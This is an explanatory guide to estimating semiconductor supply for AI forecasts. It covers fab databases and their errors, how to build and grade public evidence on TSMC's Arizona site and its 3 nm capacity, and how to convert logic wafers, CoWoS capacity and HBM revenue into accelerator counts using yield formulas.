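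Industry-association lists are better for finding projects than for measuring their capacity. *The CHIPS Act Has Sparked $200 Billion in Investments* (Semiconductor Industry Association, 2022) lists the city, company, category, investment and expected jobs for each US project. It doesn't give wafer capacity, and its $210 billion total includes plants that make materials and equipment. Semiconductor Engineering's *Annual Global IC Fabs And Facilities Report* covers announcements worldwide.

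Volunteers also maintain free online lists of fabs, with columns for the owner, location, cost, opening date, wafer size, node and monthly capacity. The lists help match a fab's name to its site, but their capacity figures need more care, because a single figure may combine several nodes and may stay unchanged for years after a fab expands. A forecaster should trace each figure to its original source and date it by that source, not by the last edit to the list.

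### How the OECD built its database

The OECD Semiconductor Production Database, introduced in December 2025, lists 1,433 fabs. Of these, 1,326 are in production, 53 are under construction and 54 are planned. The total includes 145 research and pilot lines.

The OECD's status categories are broader than SEMI's. "Planned" covers both a fab where construction will start next quarter and one where it may not start for five years or more. "Under construction" includes finished buildings that are still receiving machines. Because the OECD counts first silicon as production, the hypothetical fab above would move from "under construction" to "in production" in late 2026, before it had made any wafers for customers.

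The OECD merged three commercial datasets, each of which covers fabs or details that another lacks: World Fab Watch from the third quarter of 2025, 300mm Watch from September 2024 and the Semico database from summer 2023. Its staff then checked and filled in records using company accounts, expert interviews, media reports and exchanges with the governments and companies in its semiconductor network. The OECD presents the result as a snapshot of September 2025, but the Semico data was about two years old by then. If a fab appeared only in the Semico data and desk research found nothing newer, its record could be missing about two years of changes.

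Outside readers can't check for this, because the OECD publishes only aggregates. Its agreements with the data providers prevent it from disclosing information about individual companies, which also limits how finely it can break down the totals. The OECD says that respecting the limits on sharing detailed industry data helps maintain companies' trust. A forecaster who doubts the US total therefore can't see which fabs are in it or replace an outdated row.

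The OECD and SEMI also count different kinds of facilities. The OECD includes research and pilot lines but excludes plants that only grow crystal layers on wafers (epitaxy). According to LaPedus, in *Which Chipmakers Are Building New Fabs in '25?*, SEMI's counts of new fabs do the reverse. A difference between their totals may therefore come from definitions rather than new construction.

The OECD does not give confidence intervals for its capacity figures. A confidence interval describes how much an estimate would vary if researchers repeated a measurement or drew another sample, and the OECD has no such sample. Many of the figures are a data provider's educated guesses about particular fabs, and the data don't show how far those guesses usually are from the truth. An interval calculated from them would look precise without measuring the actual error.

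Forecasters need a range for a fab's capacity, which they can set by judgement. If one database lists the fab's 3 nm capacity as 100,000 wafers a month and another lists 40,000, the range should be at least that wide. It may need to be wider, because both providers read the same company announcements and could repeat the same mistake.

### Errors the OECD found

When the OECD compared the commercial databases with companies' own websites, the nodes often didn't match. Samsung's contract chipmaking business gives a clear example.

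| Source | Samsung logic nodes, in nm |
|---|---|
| Samsung's website | 3, 4, 5, 7, 8, 14, 28, 70, 90, 130, 180 |
| SEMI's World Fab Watch | 3, 8, 9, 11, 28 |
| TechInsights' 300mm Watch | 3, 5, 10, 14, 20, 28, 40, 65 |

Only one of the two databases lists Samsung's 5 nm capacity. For GlobalFoundries, World Fab Watch omits the 28, 55 and 130 nm processes that the company offers and includes 9 and 180 nm processes that are not on the company's list. Filtering World Fab Watch for 10 nm and below would therefore include some GlobalFoundries capacity, although the most advanced process the company lists is 12 nm.

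SEMI introduces a more systematic error by listing only one node per fab, often the newest the fab can make. All of the fab's capacity then appears under that node. If a fab processes 40,000 wafers a month at 3 nm and 60,000 at 5 nm, a record listing only 3 nm would show 100,000 at 3 nm and none at 5 nm. An AI forecast based on that record would overstate the wafers available for Nvidia's Rubin chips and omit those available for Blackwell.

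Grouping nodes into ranges removes some of this error. Both parts of that fab would fall into the OECD's range below 6 nm, so the total would be right. But the forecaster would not know how that capacity was split between chip generations, which is much of the information needed to estimate computing power.

Capacity in China is probably higher than the databases show. Chinese chipmakers have little reason to publicise their capabilities while other governments worry about overcapacity and restrict exports. The OECD also notes that database providers have sometimes added investments only after the media reported them.

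Records of future fabs can also be wrong in the other direction, by including projects that don't open as expected. The lighting and sensor company ams-OSRAM began expanding its site in Kulim, Malaysia, in 2022. The 2023 data listed the project as highly likely to start operations in the fourth quarter. The company scaled the project back in 2024, and since the third quarter of that year the data have not shown it opening in the near future. Construction had already begun at Kulim, so the start of construction does not guarantee new capacity. The OECD found similar patterns for Intel's planned fab in Magdeburg, Germany, and for Samsung fabs in Pyeongtaek, South Korea.

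The latest edition of a database shows only a fab's current schedule, so subscribers can keep old editions to see how often the date has moved. A fab that has slipped by two quarters in each of the last two years deserves less confidence than one that has kept to its plan.

### Checking a row before using it

Anyone who plans to use a row in an AI forecast can catch most of these errors with a few checks:

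1. Find the other rows for the same site. A fab with three phases may have three rows, or one row that covers them all, and adding the two versions together counts the same capacity twice.
2. Confirm the wafer size and convert it if necessary.
3. Compare the schedule with earlier editions and the company's latest statement. LaPedus gives 18 months to two years from the start of construction to volume production, while TSMC's chief executive gives two to three years for construction alone, so a short schedule for a leading-edge fab needs evidence.
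4. Use capacity quarter by quarter, and allow for the time that wafers spend in the fab.
5. Compare the node with the company's website and a second database, and split the capacity if the fab runs more than one.
6. Check whether the fab accepts outside orders. Nvidia can buy wafers from a contract manufacturer, but not from a fab that makes only its owner's designs.
7. Calculate the result again with the fab delayed, and once more without it.

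These checks can change the answer by a factor of ten. The table applies some of them to the invented fab, assuming that it runs at full capacity, that wafers take three months to process and that a second database assigns 30% of the capacity to 5 nm.

| Calculation | 3 nm wafers finished in 2027 |
|---|---|
| Full capacity for 12 months | 360,000 |
| Capacity added up by quarter | 201,000 |
| Without wafers still in the fab at year-end | 111,000 |
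| Without the 30% at 5 nm | 78,000 |
| With production starting one quarter late | 36,000 |

The delay alone cuts the total by more than half, because it removes the busiest quarter from the year's output. Over a longer period it would matter much less, because the fab would be running at full capacity by 2029 with or without the delay.

Even a correct record leaves out packaging capacity, which an AI forecaster also needs to know. The fab databases cover only wafer production, though the OECD plans to extend its own to packaging. The invented record, for example, has no field showing whether anyone could package the fab's wafers.

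The databases also don't record the share of wafers that go to AI. Their fields describe what a fab can make, not who buys it, so a 3 nm fab's entry looks the same whether it makes phone processors or AI accelerators. Similarly, the entry for a DRAM fab doesn't separate HBM from ordinary memory. If AI chip designers bought 11% of the logic fab's 78,000 wafers, about the share that Epoch AI estimates for four US designers across all leading-edge logic, they would get roughly 8,600. If they bought all of them, they would get about nine times as many.

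## Gathering and grading public evidence on a fab

A forecaster who can't afford a commercial database, or who doubts one of its entries, can build a record for a fab from public documents. TSMC's site in Phoenix, Arizona, is a good example because the US government subsidised it and published unusually detailed documents about it. These support an estimate of about 20,000 wafers a month in late 2026, with a range of 10,000 to 30,000.

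### Confirming the site and its status

Company announcements come first, but they describe plans and don't show what was later built. TSMC (2020) announced one Arizona fab with a capacity of 20,000 wafers a month at 5 nm, starting in 2024. TSMC (2022) announced a second fab for 3 nm.

The *Draft Environmental Assessment for TSMC Arizona* (2024) is more useful because it gives the site's address, construction dates, permits and expected demand for water and power. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which runs the subsidy programme under the CHIPS Act of 2022, published it because it had to study the site's environmental effects before paying out any money. Forecasters may see fewer such documents in future because, according to NIST, a later law exempts some subsidised chip projects from this review.

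| Building | Process | Construction began | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First fab (Phase 1) | N4 and N5 | April 2021 | In volume production |
| Second fab (Phase 2) | N3 | February 2022 | Building complete, production due in second half of 2027 |
| Third fab (Phase 3) | N2 and A16, TSMC's 1.6 nm class | April 2025 | Under construction |

Inconsistent names for the buildings cause mistakes. The trade press calls the whole Arizona site Fab 21 and its buildings phases, modules or fabs. New Electronics reports that construction of the second Arizona facility began in April 2025, but NIST had described that building as partly complete in May 2024. Tom's Hardware reports that construction of the third fab began in April 2025, so New Electronics probably attached the right date to the wrong building.

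Building permits can settle some of these questions. The Arizona site needs more than 600, covering everything from the structural shell to hazardous materials. An occupancy approval is better evidence of progress than a construction permit, which only allows work to begin. The first fab had approval for partial occupancy by May 2024, although Shilov (2022), in *TSMC Unveils Major U.S. Fab Expansion Plans*, had reported construction complete a year and a half earlier. Shilov may have meant only the shell, while NIST also counted the rooms and systems inside.

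Satellite images show when a builder cleared the land, put up the steel and closed the roof, so they can date construction without relying on the company. They can't show how many machines are inside, and a finished building can stay empty for years. The building's outline also includes offices and support areas as well as the production floor.

### Setting a limit from the cleanroom

The cleanroom is the filtered hall where the machines stand, and its area limits how many fit. TSMC publishes this area for some sites. *台積公司舉辦 3奈米量產暨擴廠典禮 締造先進製程重要里程碑* (2022) gives 58,000 square metres for each of the first eight phases of Fab 18, TSMC's main 3 nm site in Taiwan, and calls that twice the size of a standard logic fab. A company statement reprinted in I-Connect007's *TSMC Arizona, U.S. Department of Commerce Announce up to US$6.6 Billion* makes the same comparison for each Arizona fab. According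 to NIST, TSMC is also making its Arizona fabs as close a copy of Fab 18 as the site and local rules allow. Each Arizona building therefore probably has about 58,000 square metres of cleanroom.

To convert the area into wafers, an analyst needs a similar fab with a known capacity. Tom's Hardware's *Analyzing TSMC's fab expansion roadmap* cites reports that two or three phases of Fab 18 reached about 60,000 3 nm wafers a month by the end of 2023. That is 20,000 to 30,000 a month per phase, so a full Arizona building should have a similar capacity.

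This limit could be too low. The Fab 18 phases may still have had empty floor space in 2023, and the older N4 process takes fewer steps per wafer, so the same floor can process more wafers. TSMC's own plans provide a check. In 2022 it expected the first two Arizona fabs to make over 600,000 wafers a year once complete, or 50,000 a month, an average of 25,000 per fab. If the plan for the first fab is still the original 20,000 a month, the second would make the other 30,000.

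TSMC's longer-term plans are less specific. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC to build 30% of its 2nm and more advanced chips* describes a goal of at least 100,000 wafers a month across six buildings, with no date. On its page about the Arizona site, TSMC promises only "tens of thousands" of wafers a month.

### Narrowing the range with equipment

A building's capacity depends on the machines in it. To judge what the subsidy would change, NIST estimated that the first fab could reach 50–70% of its full capacity with only the equipment TSMC had obtained by 8 April 2024. That is 10,000 to 14,000 wafers a month if full capacity is 20,000, or 15,000 to 21,000 if it is 30,000.

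The assessment is somewhat unclear about what NIST counted. Its summary refers to equipment "installed and operational" by that date, but a later passage includes machines that TSMC had bought and not yet installed. The estimate is also more than two years old, and TSMC has probably added machines since.

Subsidy agreements can help date later purchases. The Arizona award provides up to $6.6 billion for equipment, and the Commerce Department pays it out as TSMC completes project milestones, according to I-Connect007's *Biden-Harris Administration*. A payment is therefore evidence of progress, but a wafer count can't be inferred from it unless the government publishes the milestone. TSMC's capital spending is even harder to use for a single fab because the total covers every site. TechNode puts it at $60–64 billion for 2026, with 70–80% going to advanced processes.

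ASML reports how many EUV machines it sells each quarter and how its sales divide between regions, but it doesn't publish deliveries by fab. The US share includes machines for Intel, Samsung and Micron as well as TSMC. A count of the EUV machines at the second Arizona fab, multiplied by SemiAnalysis' estimate of wafers per machine, could give an upper limit on the fab's output.

US trade statistics divide imports of chipmaking machines by country of origin and by state, so a jump in shipments from the Netherlands to Arizona would suggest that new ASML machines had arrived. But they might be for Intel, which also has fabs near Phoenix, rather than TSMC, and they might be older types of lithography machine, which ASML also sells. Counting customs entries could also overstate the number of machines, because a large machine can arrive in several shipments.

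### Dating the ramp-up

Start dates move in both directions, as the Arizona documents show.

| Date of statement | First fab | Second fab |
|---|---|---|
| May 2020 | 2024 | Not yet announced |
| December 2022 | 2024 | 2026 |
| May 2024 | First half of 2025 | 2028 |
| 2026 | In production since late 2024 | Second half of 2027 |

Fortune (2024) attributes the first fab's delay to a shortage of workers who could install advanced equipment and to problems with safety and management. According to the City of Phoenix, the fab then began volume production slightly ahead of the revised date, and its yields are comparable to those in Taiwan. The second fab was at one point two years behind schedule but has since made up some of that time. NIST's record of the award still gives the old date of 2028, which can easily mislead readers.

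Machine installation is a better starting point for a forecast than the start of construction. TSMC began installing machines in its first Arizona fab in December 2022 and reached volume production about two years later. For the second fab, EMSNow's *TSMC Reportedly Accelerates Arizona 2nd Fab, Eyes 3Q26 Tool Install* cites a report from the Japanese newspaper Nikkei that machines would start arriving between July and September 2026. Preparing the production lines can then take up to a year, or longer for the most advanced chips. That fits TSMC's target of late 2027, but if the second fab takes as long as the first, production would start in the second half of 2028.

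Either way, the second fab adds nothing to volume production in 2026. An analyst who counts it because the building is complete would more than double their estimate of the site's capacity.

### Estimating how much capacity is in use

TSMC doesn't publish utilisation for individual fabs, and its company-wide figures are too broad to reveal it. TSMC's capacity page lists total capacity of more than 17 million 300 mm-equivalent wafers in 2025. A fab with capacity for 20,000 wafers a month adds 240,000 a year, or about 1.4% of the total, so rounding could hide it.

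TSMC also reports each process's share of its revenue. TrendForce's *TSMC's 3nm Reportedly to Overtake 5nm as Top Revenue Node in 2H26* (2026) gives 25% for 3 nm in the first quarter of 2026 and 30% in the second. The increase suggests 3 nm sales were growing faster than its other sales, but price rises also increase the share, and the figures combine all of TSMC's sites.

Power and water use seem more promising because they are specific to one site. NIST expected each Arizona fab to use 2.85 gigawatt-hours of electricity a day at full production, an average of about 119 megawatts. If a utility published the first fab's actual use, an analyst could compare it with that figure, allowing for air filtration, cooling and other systems that run even when the fab is processing few wafers. If, for illustration, those systems accounted for half of full power, a fab drawing 70% of full power would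 be making only 40% of its maximum number of wafers.

Water use is a worse guide to capacity. NIST puts city water demand at 4.75 million gallons a day for the first fab, 5.70 million for the second and 6.84 million for the third. Each figure is exactly 20% higher than the one before, although the expected electricity demand is the same for all three fabs, so the increases look like a planning assumption. Days after NIST published the assessment, TSMC raised the total from 14.6 million gallons a day to 17.3 million, or 18%. Anyone estimating wafer output from water use would have raised their estimate of the site's capacity by the same percentage. The site will also need less city water per wafer once it opens a planned recycling plant, which must happen by June 2028 under its wastewater permit.

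These water and power figures can't confirm the capacity estimate, because NIST based them on Fab 18, the same site used for the wafers-per-building estimate. They are also forecasts of demand at full production, and a utility that has reserved that much supply may not have delivered it.

Employment is also a poor guide to output. NIST expected TSMC Arizona's three fabs to employ 3,250 operational workers in total, but the City of Phoenix reports that the company already employs more than 3,500 there, with one fab in production. Estimating output from headcount would wrongly suggest that all three fabs were running at full capacity.

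### The estimate for Arizona

Only the first fab counts towards Arizona's current volume production. Its capacity would be 10,000 wafers a month if TSMC had planned for 20,000, had only half the machines by April 2024 and had added none since. That is possible but unlikely after two years of production. The upper end of 30,000 comes from the most favourable comparison with Fab 18. A higher figure would leave less than 20,000 for the second fab under the 2022 plan, even though the two buildings have similar cleanrooms.

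TSMC's original plan of 20,000 wafers a month is a reasonable central estimate of the fab's capacity. Actual wafer starts are probably a little lower, since few fabs run at full capacity. At 90% utilisation, the fab would start 18,000 wafers a month. That adjustment is small compared with the uncertainty about capacity.

Figures from less reliable websites show why the range needs a basis in documents. PolicyRisk's *TSMC Fab 21 Phase 2 (Arizona)*, an unsigned record, gives 10,000 to 30,000 wafers a month for the first fab. Silicon Wire's *TSMC Arizona Turns Profitable* reports a rise from about 10,000 to 30,000 by mid-2025. Both fit the estimate, but neither shows how anyone measured the output. Borecraft's *TSMC's Arizona fab is finally profitable after $1.25B in losses*, drafted with AI assistance, gives 90,000 to 100,000. That is about twice what TSMC planned for two finished fabs, so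 it may be a garbled version of the long-term goal for the whole site.

### Grading the figures

A simple scale helps keep a company's disclosure separate from a rumour in the same spreadsheet.

| Grade | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosed by the maker | 20,000 wafers a month planned for the first Arizona fab | The figure may be a plan, or out of date |
| Derived from disclosures | 10,000–14,000 from the equipment obtained by April 2024 | The calculation depends on its assumptions |
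| Estimated by a named analyst | 150,000 3 nm wafers a month in the first half of 2026, from the investment firm Wedbush | The method may be private |
| Attributed to unnamed suppliers | 160,000–175,000 3 nm wafers a month in the second quarter of 2026 | Readers can't judge what the source knew |

A figure with no traceable source, such as Borecraft's, should stay out of the calculation.

A derived figure can't have a better grade than its weakest input. The range of 20,000 to 30,000 wafers per building relies on TSMC's published cleanroom area and on press reports about Fab 18's output. It therefore gets the same grade as claims from unnamed suppliers, unless someone can trace the press reports to a better source.

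The grade covers only where a number came from, so an analyst also has to record its date and what it measures. TSMC's disclosures about its own plans are good evidence of what it intended at the time, but the company missed its original start date for the second fab. Taiwan News reports that TSMC's chairman at the time, Mark Liu, equated 600,000 Arizona wafers a year with $10 billion in revenue, or about $16,700 a wafer. TSMC's announcement gave a figure of more than $40 billion, which was the value of the end products made with those wafers. Someone who mistook that for TSMC's revenue would calculate a wafer price four times too high.

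The 600,000 figure also appears in TSMC's 2022 annual report. The announcement, the annual report and the Taiwan News article all contain the same statement by TSMC, although a spreadsheet could list them as three sources.

### Tracing the 3 nm figure

The same problem is harder to spot when the original source is anonymous. In June 2026 TechNode, which covers Chinese technology, reported that TSMC had raised its 3 nm capacity to 160,000–175,000 wafers a month in the second quarter. It cited the Chinese site Icsmart and unnamed supply chain sources. A day earlier, Sina's *台积电3纳米制程考虑涨价15%，月产能仍无法满足AI芯片需求* (2026) had given the same range, citing another Chinese outlet, Jiemian, and unnamed sources.

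Other articles credit an earlier source, the Taiwanese newspaper Commercial Times. They include Sohail's *TSMC's 3nm Wafer Supply Remains Constrained For AI Customers* and TrendForce's *TSMC Reportedly Eyes Up to 15% 3nm Price Hike in 2H26* (2026), which was published on 27 May, more than two weeks before TechNode's report. According to TrendForce, Commercial Times cited unnamed sources for an increase from about 130,000 wafers a month in early 2026. At about the same time, Nenni posted *TSMC's 3nm chip projected a 15% price increase in the second half*, an English version of a Taiwanese article with the same numbers.

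Besides giving the same range, most of the articles mention a 15% price rise and customers still waiting in line, and several add, in nearly the same words, that AI demand is growing far faster than the market expected. Reporters working separately would be unlikely to choose the same details and phrases, so all of these articles most likely go back to Commercial Times and its unnamed sources.

The claim also changed as it spread. Jiemian reported that capacity "will reach" the range in the second quarter, while TechNode treated the increase as complete. Sohail's headline gave only the top of the range, 175,000 units a month, and called it production rather than capacity. A reader who saw the headline first could mistake an upper estimate of TSMC's capacity for a count of its actual output.

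Additional articles that repeat the same source add almost no evidence. Suppose a capacity figure has a 50% chance of being right, and a supplier is three times as likely to report it if it is right as if it is wrong. One supplier's report raises the probability to 75%. Three suppliers who reached the figure independently would raise it to 96%, because multiplying 3 × 3 × 3 gives odds of 27 to 1. Three articles that repeat one supplier leave it at 75%. Even three suppliers may not be independent if they all heard the figure at the same TSMC briefing.

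Other reports give different figures. TrendForce's *TSMC 3nm Monthly Wafer Starts to Hit 180K by Early 4Q26* (2026) relays a figure of nearly 150,000 for the first half of the year from Economic Daily News, another Taiwanese newspaper. In September, Commercial Times also reported 150,000 for that period, this time citing Wedbush. Economic Daily News described its figure as the level TSMC had reached. If 150,000 is instead an average for the half-year, the numbers might be compatible, since a steady rise from 130,000 to 170,000 would average 150,000.

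Estimates for earlier dates disagree even more. TrendForce's *TSMC 3nm Monthly Capacity May Hit 180K Wafers by 2026* (2026), again citing Economic Daily News, gives 120,000 to 130,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025, while Global Semi Research, drawing on an expert interview, puts capacity above 150,000. Nystedt (2026) relayed media reports of 160,000 in January. DigiTimes reported in July 2024 that output would climb to 125,000 that year, so the lower estimate would imply almost no growth in 2025. For the second quarter of 2026, a forecaster should use a range of at least 150,000 to 175,000 and grade it as coming from unnamed suppliers.

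Independent reporting supports the original article's claim that TSMC was raising prices. The journalist Tim Culpan used his own sources and found that TSMC was raising prices on all processes at 7 nm and below, mostly by 5–10%, according to UDN's *不僅3奈米！傳台積電先進製程晶片將全面漲價 「範圍曝光」超出預期*. This supported the rumour of an increase but changed its size and scope. In August, Dong's *追随三星，台积电所有制程，涨价10~15%？* cited TrendForce and the bank Nomura for a rise of up to 15% on some 3 nm wafers. Neither Culpan's sources nor the August report addressed how many wafers TSMC could make, so the capacity claim printed beside the price claim has no such outside support.

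## Estimating how many accelerators can be built

A supply-side estimate converts a quarter's logic wafers, CoWoS wafers and HBM separately into the number of accelerators each could supply. The smallest of the three numbers is a ceiling on output, which the forecaster can compare with a count of accelerators sold. Epoch AI estimates all three inputs for each quarter of 2024 and 2025 in its AI Chip Components dataset (2026), and the same methods work for later quarters.

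### Logic wafers from TSMC's revenue

TSMC doesn't publish the number of wafers it makes at each node, but its quarterly accounts give the revenue from each one. Dividing by an average price gives the count:

**wafers shipped = revenue at the node ÷ average price per wafer**

TSMC earned $8.01 billion from 3 nm wafers in the fourth quarter of 2025. At Epoch AI's central price of $20,000 per wafer, that is about 400,000 wafers, or 133,000 a month. SemiAnalysis estimated 385,000 for the same quarter. For all of 2025, Epoch AI's figures total about 1.28 million wafers and SemiAnalysis' total 1.19 million. Epoch AI's count is higher in every quarter, by 4% to 13%, which suggests that its price is slightly too low.

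The price is the weak point of the method. Epoch AI gives a 90% range of $17,000 to $22,000 for a 3 nm wafer, so the fourth-quarter count could be from 364,000 to 471,000 wafers. Its cost estimates use a central price of about $19,000, which would give 422,000. Customers pay different prices depending on their volumes, contracts and version of the process, so the average price can change even when no individual price does.

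The same method provides an outside check on the 3 nm capacity rumour, which lacked one. TSMC reported NT$320.6 billion in 3 nm revenue for the second quarter of 2026. Its earnings release gives total revenue as both NT$1,270.4 billion and $40.20 billion, which implies an exchange rate of NT$31.6 to the dollar. The 3 nm revenue was therefore about $10.1 billion, enough for 507,000 wafers at $20,000 each, or 169,000 a month. That is within the range of 160,000 to 175,000 that TechNode and others attributed to unnamed suppliers. Epoch AI's price range gives 154,000 to 199,000 a month, so the check makes the rumour more plausible, but the true figure could still be somewhat higher or lower. The estimate also measures shipments, which reflect wafers that TSMC started about a quarter earlier.

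TSMC reports that 3 nm supplied 30% of its wafer revenue, which was NT$1,073.7 billion of its NT$1,270.4 billion total revenue. An easy mistake is to apply the 30% to total revenue ($40.20 billion), which would give 603,000 wafers, about 19% too many.

Price rises cause a similar error. If TSMC charges 15% more and the analyst keeps the old price, the estimate comes out 15% too high. The third quarter of 2026 may be an example, because suppliers had expected an increase of up to 15% in the second half. The Tribune's *TSMC Q3 (July- Sep) profit jumps 68.7% to USD 23.9 billion* (2026) reports total revenue of $46.72 billion, with 3 nm accounting for 33% of wafer revenue. If wafers made up the same share of total revenue as in the second quarter, 3 nm wafers brought in about $13 billion.

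| Assumed price | 3 nm wafers shipped, third quarter of 2026 | Per month | Growth from second quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20,000 | 651,000 | 217,000 | 28% |
| $23,000 | 567,000 | 189,000 | 12% |

The second row is more plausible, since Taiwanese press reports forecast that TSMC would reach only about 180,000 wafer starts a month early in the fourth quarter. A figure slightly above reported capacity is possible. In *The Great AI Silicon Shortage*, a SemiAnalysis post, Chiam, Xie and Wang (2026) expected 3 nm utilisation to exceed 100% in the second half of the year, partly because TSMC was moving some process steps to other fabs. The true price could still lie between the two rows, as suppliers mentioned increases of up to 15%.

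Forecasters will need to update the price again in 2027. According to CNA's *TSMC to raise chipmaking prices by up to 10% in 2027*, which cites Nikkei Asia, base prices will rise by 5–10% from the start of the year. A 15% rise followed by a 10% rise would put the price 26.5% above its starting point. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase* reports that customers who want more than their original allocation may also pay premiums that raise some costs by as much as 25%. AI companies are the most likely to pay these premiums, so their wafers may cost more than the average.

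Epoch AI then divides TSMC's wafer count by TSMC's estimated 90% share of advanced capacity, which raises the fourth-quarter figure to 445,000 wafers worldwide. An analyst studying Nvidia's or Google's main accelerators should leave this step out, because those chips use TSMC wafers and the step adds wafers from other manufacturers.

### CoWoS wafers from year-end estimates

TSMC does not publish its CoWoS capacity or revenue figures that could be used to calculate it. Epoch AI therefore collects analysts' estimates of year-end capacity and interpolates linearly between them.

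| Date | CoWoS wafers a month | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2023 | 13,000–16,000 | 14,500 |
| End of 2024 | 35,000–40,000 | 37,500 |
| End of 2025 | 65,000–75,000 | 70,000 |
| End of 2026 (forecast) | 90,000–110,000 | 100,000 |

Between the last two midpoints, monthly capacity grows by 30,000 wafers over 12 months, or 2,500 each month. The estimate is therefore 72,500 wafers for January 2026, 75,000 for February and 77,500 for March, which adds up to 225,000 for the first quarter. The total for the year is 1.035 million, compared with 1.2 million if every month ran at the year-end rate.

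The straight line is also an assumption. If TSMC had added nothing until July and then expanded steadily to 100,000, the 2026 total would be 945,000, about 9% lower. The first-quarter total would fall by less, from 225,000 to 210,000, but the second-quarter total would fall by more, from 247,500 to 210,000. Errors of this kind partly cancel over a longer period, which is one reason Epoch AI has more confidence in its annual figures than in its quarterly ones.

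Newer reports suggest that the forecast for 2026 was too low. Tom's Hardware reports estimates, cited by TrendForce, of over 106,000 wafers a month in 2026 and a target of 227,000 in 2027. TecnoAndroid's *TSMC CoWoS* (2026) cites Taiwanese press reports of 130,000 at the end of 2026 and 260,000 at the end of 2028. Using 130,000 instead of 100,000 as the end-of-2026 figure raises the fourth-quarter estimate from 292,500 wafers to 375,000, or 28%. These figures all come from analysts or unnamed sources, so a forecaster should keep the whole range until better evidence appears.

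A TSMC total also leaves out packaging by other companies. Chiam and colleagues report that TSMC has outsourced CoWoS work to ASE and Amkor, and that Amazon and Google are adopting Intel's competing process, EMIB, to different degrees for Trainium and the TPU. TecnoAndroid reports analysts' estimates that a newer version of EMIB will have capacity equivalent to 15,000–20,000 CoWoS wafers a month in 2027 and 40,000–45,000 in 2028. Leaving out that capacity may not affect an estimate of Nvidia's chips, but it would make a worldwide estimate for 2028 clearly too low.

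### Memory from suppliers' revenue

For memory, Epoch AI works from one supplier to the whole market:

**HBM market = supplier's HBM revenue ÷ supplier's share of the HBM market**

The market shares come from the research firm Counterpoint. Suppliers don't always report HBM revenue separately, so Epoch AI estimates some of it. SK Hynix, for example, said that HBM was about 40% of its DRAM revenue in the fourth quarter of 2024. If it had sold $10 billion of DRAM and held 55% of the HBM market (both figures invented), its HBM revenue would be $4 billion and the whole market would be about $7.3 billion.

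Starting from a large supplier reduces the effect of an error in the market share. If SK Hynix's share in this example were 50% instead of 55%, the market would be $8 billion, 10% larger. Micron reported nearly $2 billion of HBM revenue in the last quarter of its 2025 financial year. With a 20% share (also invented), the market would be about $10 billion, but with a 15% share it would be about $13.3 billion, a third larger. The advantage of using Micron is that it discloses its HBM revenue directly, though its financial quarters don't match calendar quarters.

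Epoch AI checks its quarterly results against annual totals. Micron put the market at about $18 billion in 2024 and $35 billion in 2025, and Goldman Sachs estimated $36 billion for 2025. Epoch AI's quarterly figures for 2025 are $6.5 billion, $7.9 billion, $9.5 billion and $11.2 billion, which add up to $35.1 billion. Splitting $35 billion evenly would give $8.75 billion per quarter, which is 35% above Epoch AI's figure for the first quarter and 22% below its figure for the last.

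Converting HBM revenue into a number of accelerators requires a price per gigabyte, and HBM prices are harder to find than wafer prices. We can estimate one roughly from Epoch AI's estimate that the components of an H200 cost $3,480. Memory made up about 60% of component spending on AI chips in 2025. If that average holds for the H200, its 141 GB of memory cost about $2,090, or $15 per GB. Epoch AI uses $12–15 per GB for HBM2e, an older generation. At $15 per GB, the $11.2 billion HBM market in the fourth quarter of 2025 was equal to about 747 million GB.

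That price will go out of date. Chiam and colleagues reported in March 2026 that ordinary memory had become about as profitable as HBM, or more so, and they expected accelerator designers to pay more for additional HBM, most visibly in 2027. If higher prices raise HBM revenue, an analyst who keeps using $15 will overestimate how much memory was made.

### Dies per wafer and yield

The next step is to work out how many accelerators a logic wafer can supply. Dividing the wafer's area by the die's area gives too many, because rectangles don't fit neatly into a circle. A common approximation subtracts the dies lost around the edge:

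**dies per wafer ≈ πd² ÷ 4A − πd ÷ √(2A)**

Here *A* is the area of the die and *d* is the usable diameter of the wafer. Epoch AI assumes that the outer 3 mm is unusable, so *d* is 294 mm. For a die of 25 × 32 mm, or 800 mm², the first term is 84.9 and the second is 23.1, which leaves about 62 dies. Laying the dies out on a grid fits up to 67, ignoring the narrow gaps for the saw. The formula slightly underestimates the count for this die, but it requires only the area, which is often all that outsiders know.

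Lithography limits the size of a die. A standard machine can print at most 26 × 33 mm, or 858 mm², in one exposure, an area called the reticle limit. At that size, the formula gives 57 dies per wafer.

Some of the dies will have defects. The simplest yield model assumes that defects fall on the wafer at random and that one is enough to ruin a die:

**yield = e^(−A × D)**

*D* is the average number of defects per square centimetre, so *A* must now be in square centimetres too. With 0.05 defects per square centimetre, an invented but plausible figure, an 800 mm² die has an average of 8 × 0.05 = 0.4 defects. The share of dies with no defects is e^(−0.4), or 67%.

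The table shows why accelerators are much more sensitive to defects than phone processors, whose dies are closer to 100 mm².

| Die area | Dies per wafer | Good dies at 0.05 defects per cm² | Good dies at 0.10 | Loss from doubling the defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 mm² | 614 | 584 | 555 | 5% |
| 400 mm² | 137 | 112 | 92 | 18% |
| 800 mm² | 62 | 41 | 28 | 33% |

Small changes in die size also affect output more when the die is large. Enlarging a 100 mm² die by 10% reduces the number of good dies per wafer by 10%, but enlarging a 700 mm² die by 10% reduces it by 14%, because larger dies waste more of the wafer's edge and are more likely to contain defects.

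Real yields are often better than the simple model predicts. Defects tend to cluster, so several may hit the same die and leave others untouched. A common refinement adds a clustering parameter, *α*:

**yield = (1 + A × D ÷ α)^(−α)**

With *α* = 3, the yield of the 800 mm² die rises from 67% to 69% at the lower defect density and from 45% to 49% at the higher one. Designers also include spare circuits, so they can switch off a faulty part and still sell the die. The share of defect-free dies therefore understates the share that reach customers.

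TSMC and its customers do not usually disclose defect densities, so analysts often start from a yield range. Under the simple model, Epoch AI's range of 50–85% for advanced nodes corresponds to 0.087 to 0.020 defects per square centimetre for an 800 mm² die. Analysts can also use the model to calculate defect density from one die's estimated yield, then use that density to estimate the yield of a die of another size on the same process.

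Failed packages waste some of the good dies, so the number of accelerators per logic wafer is:

**accelerators per wafer = dies per wafer × die yield × packaging yield ÷ dies per accelerator**

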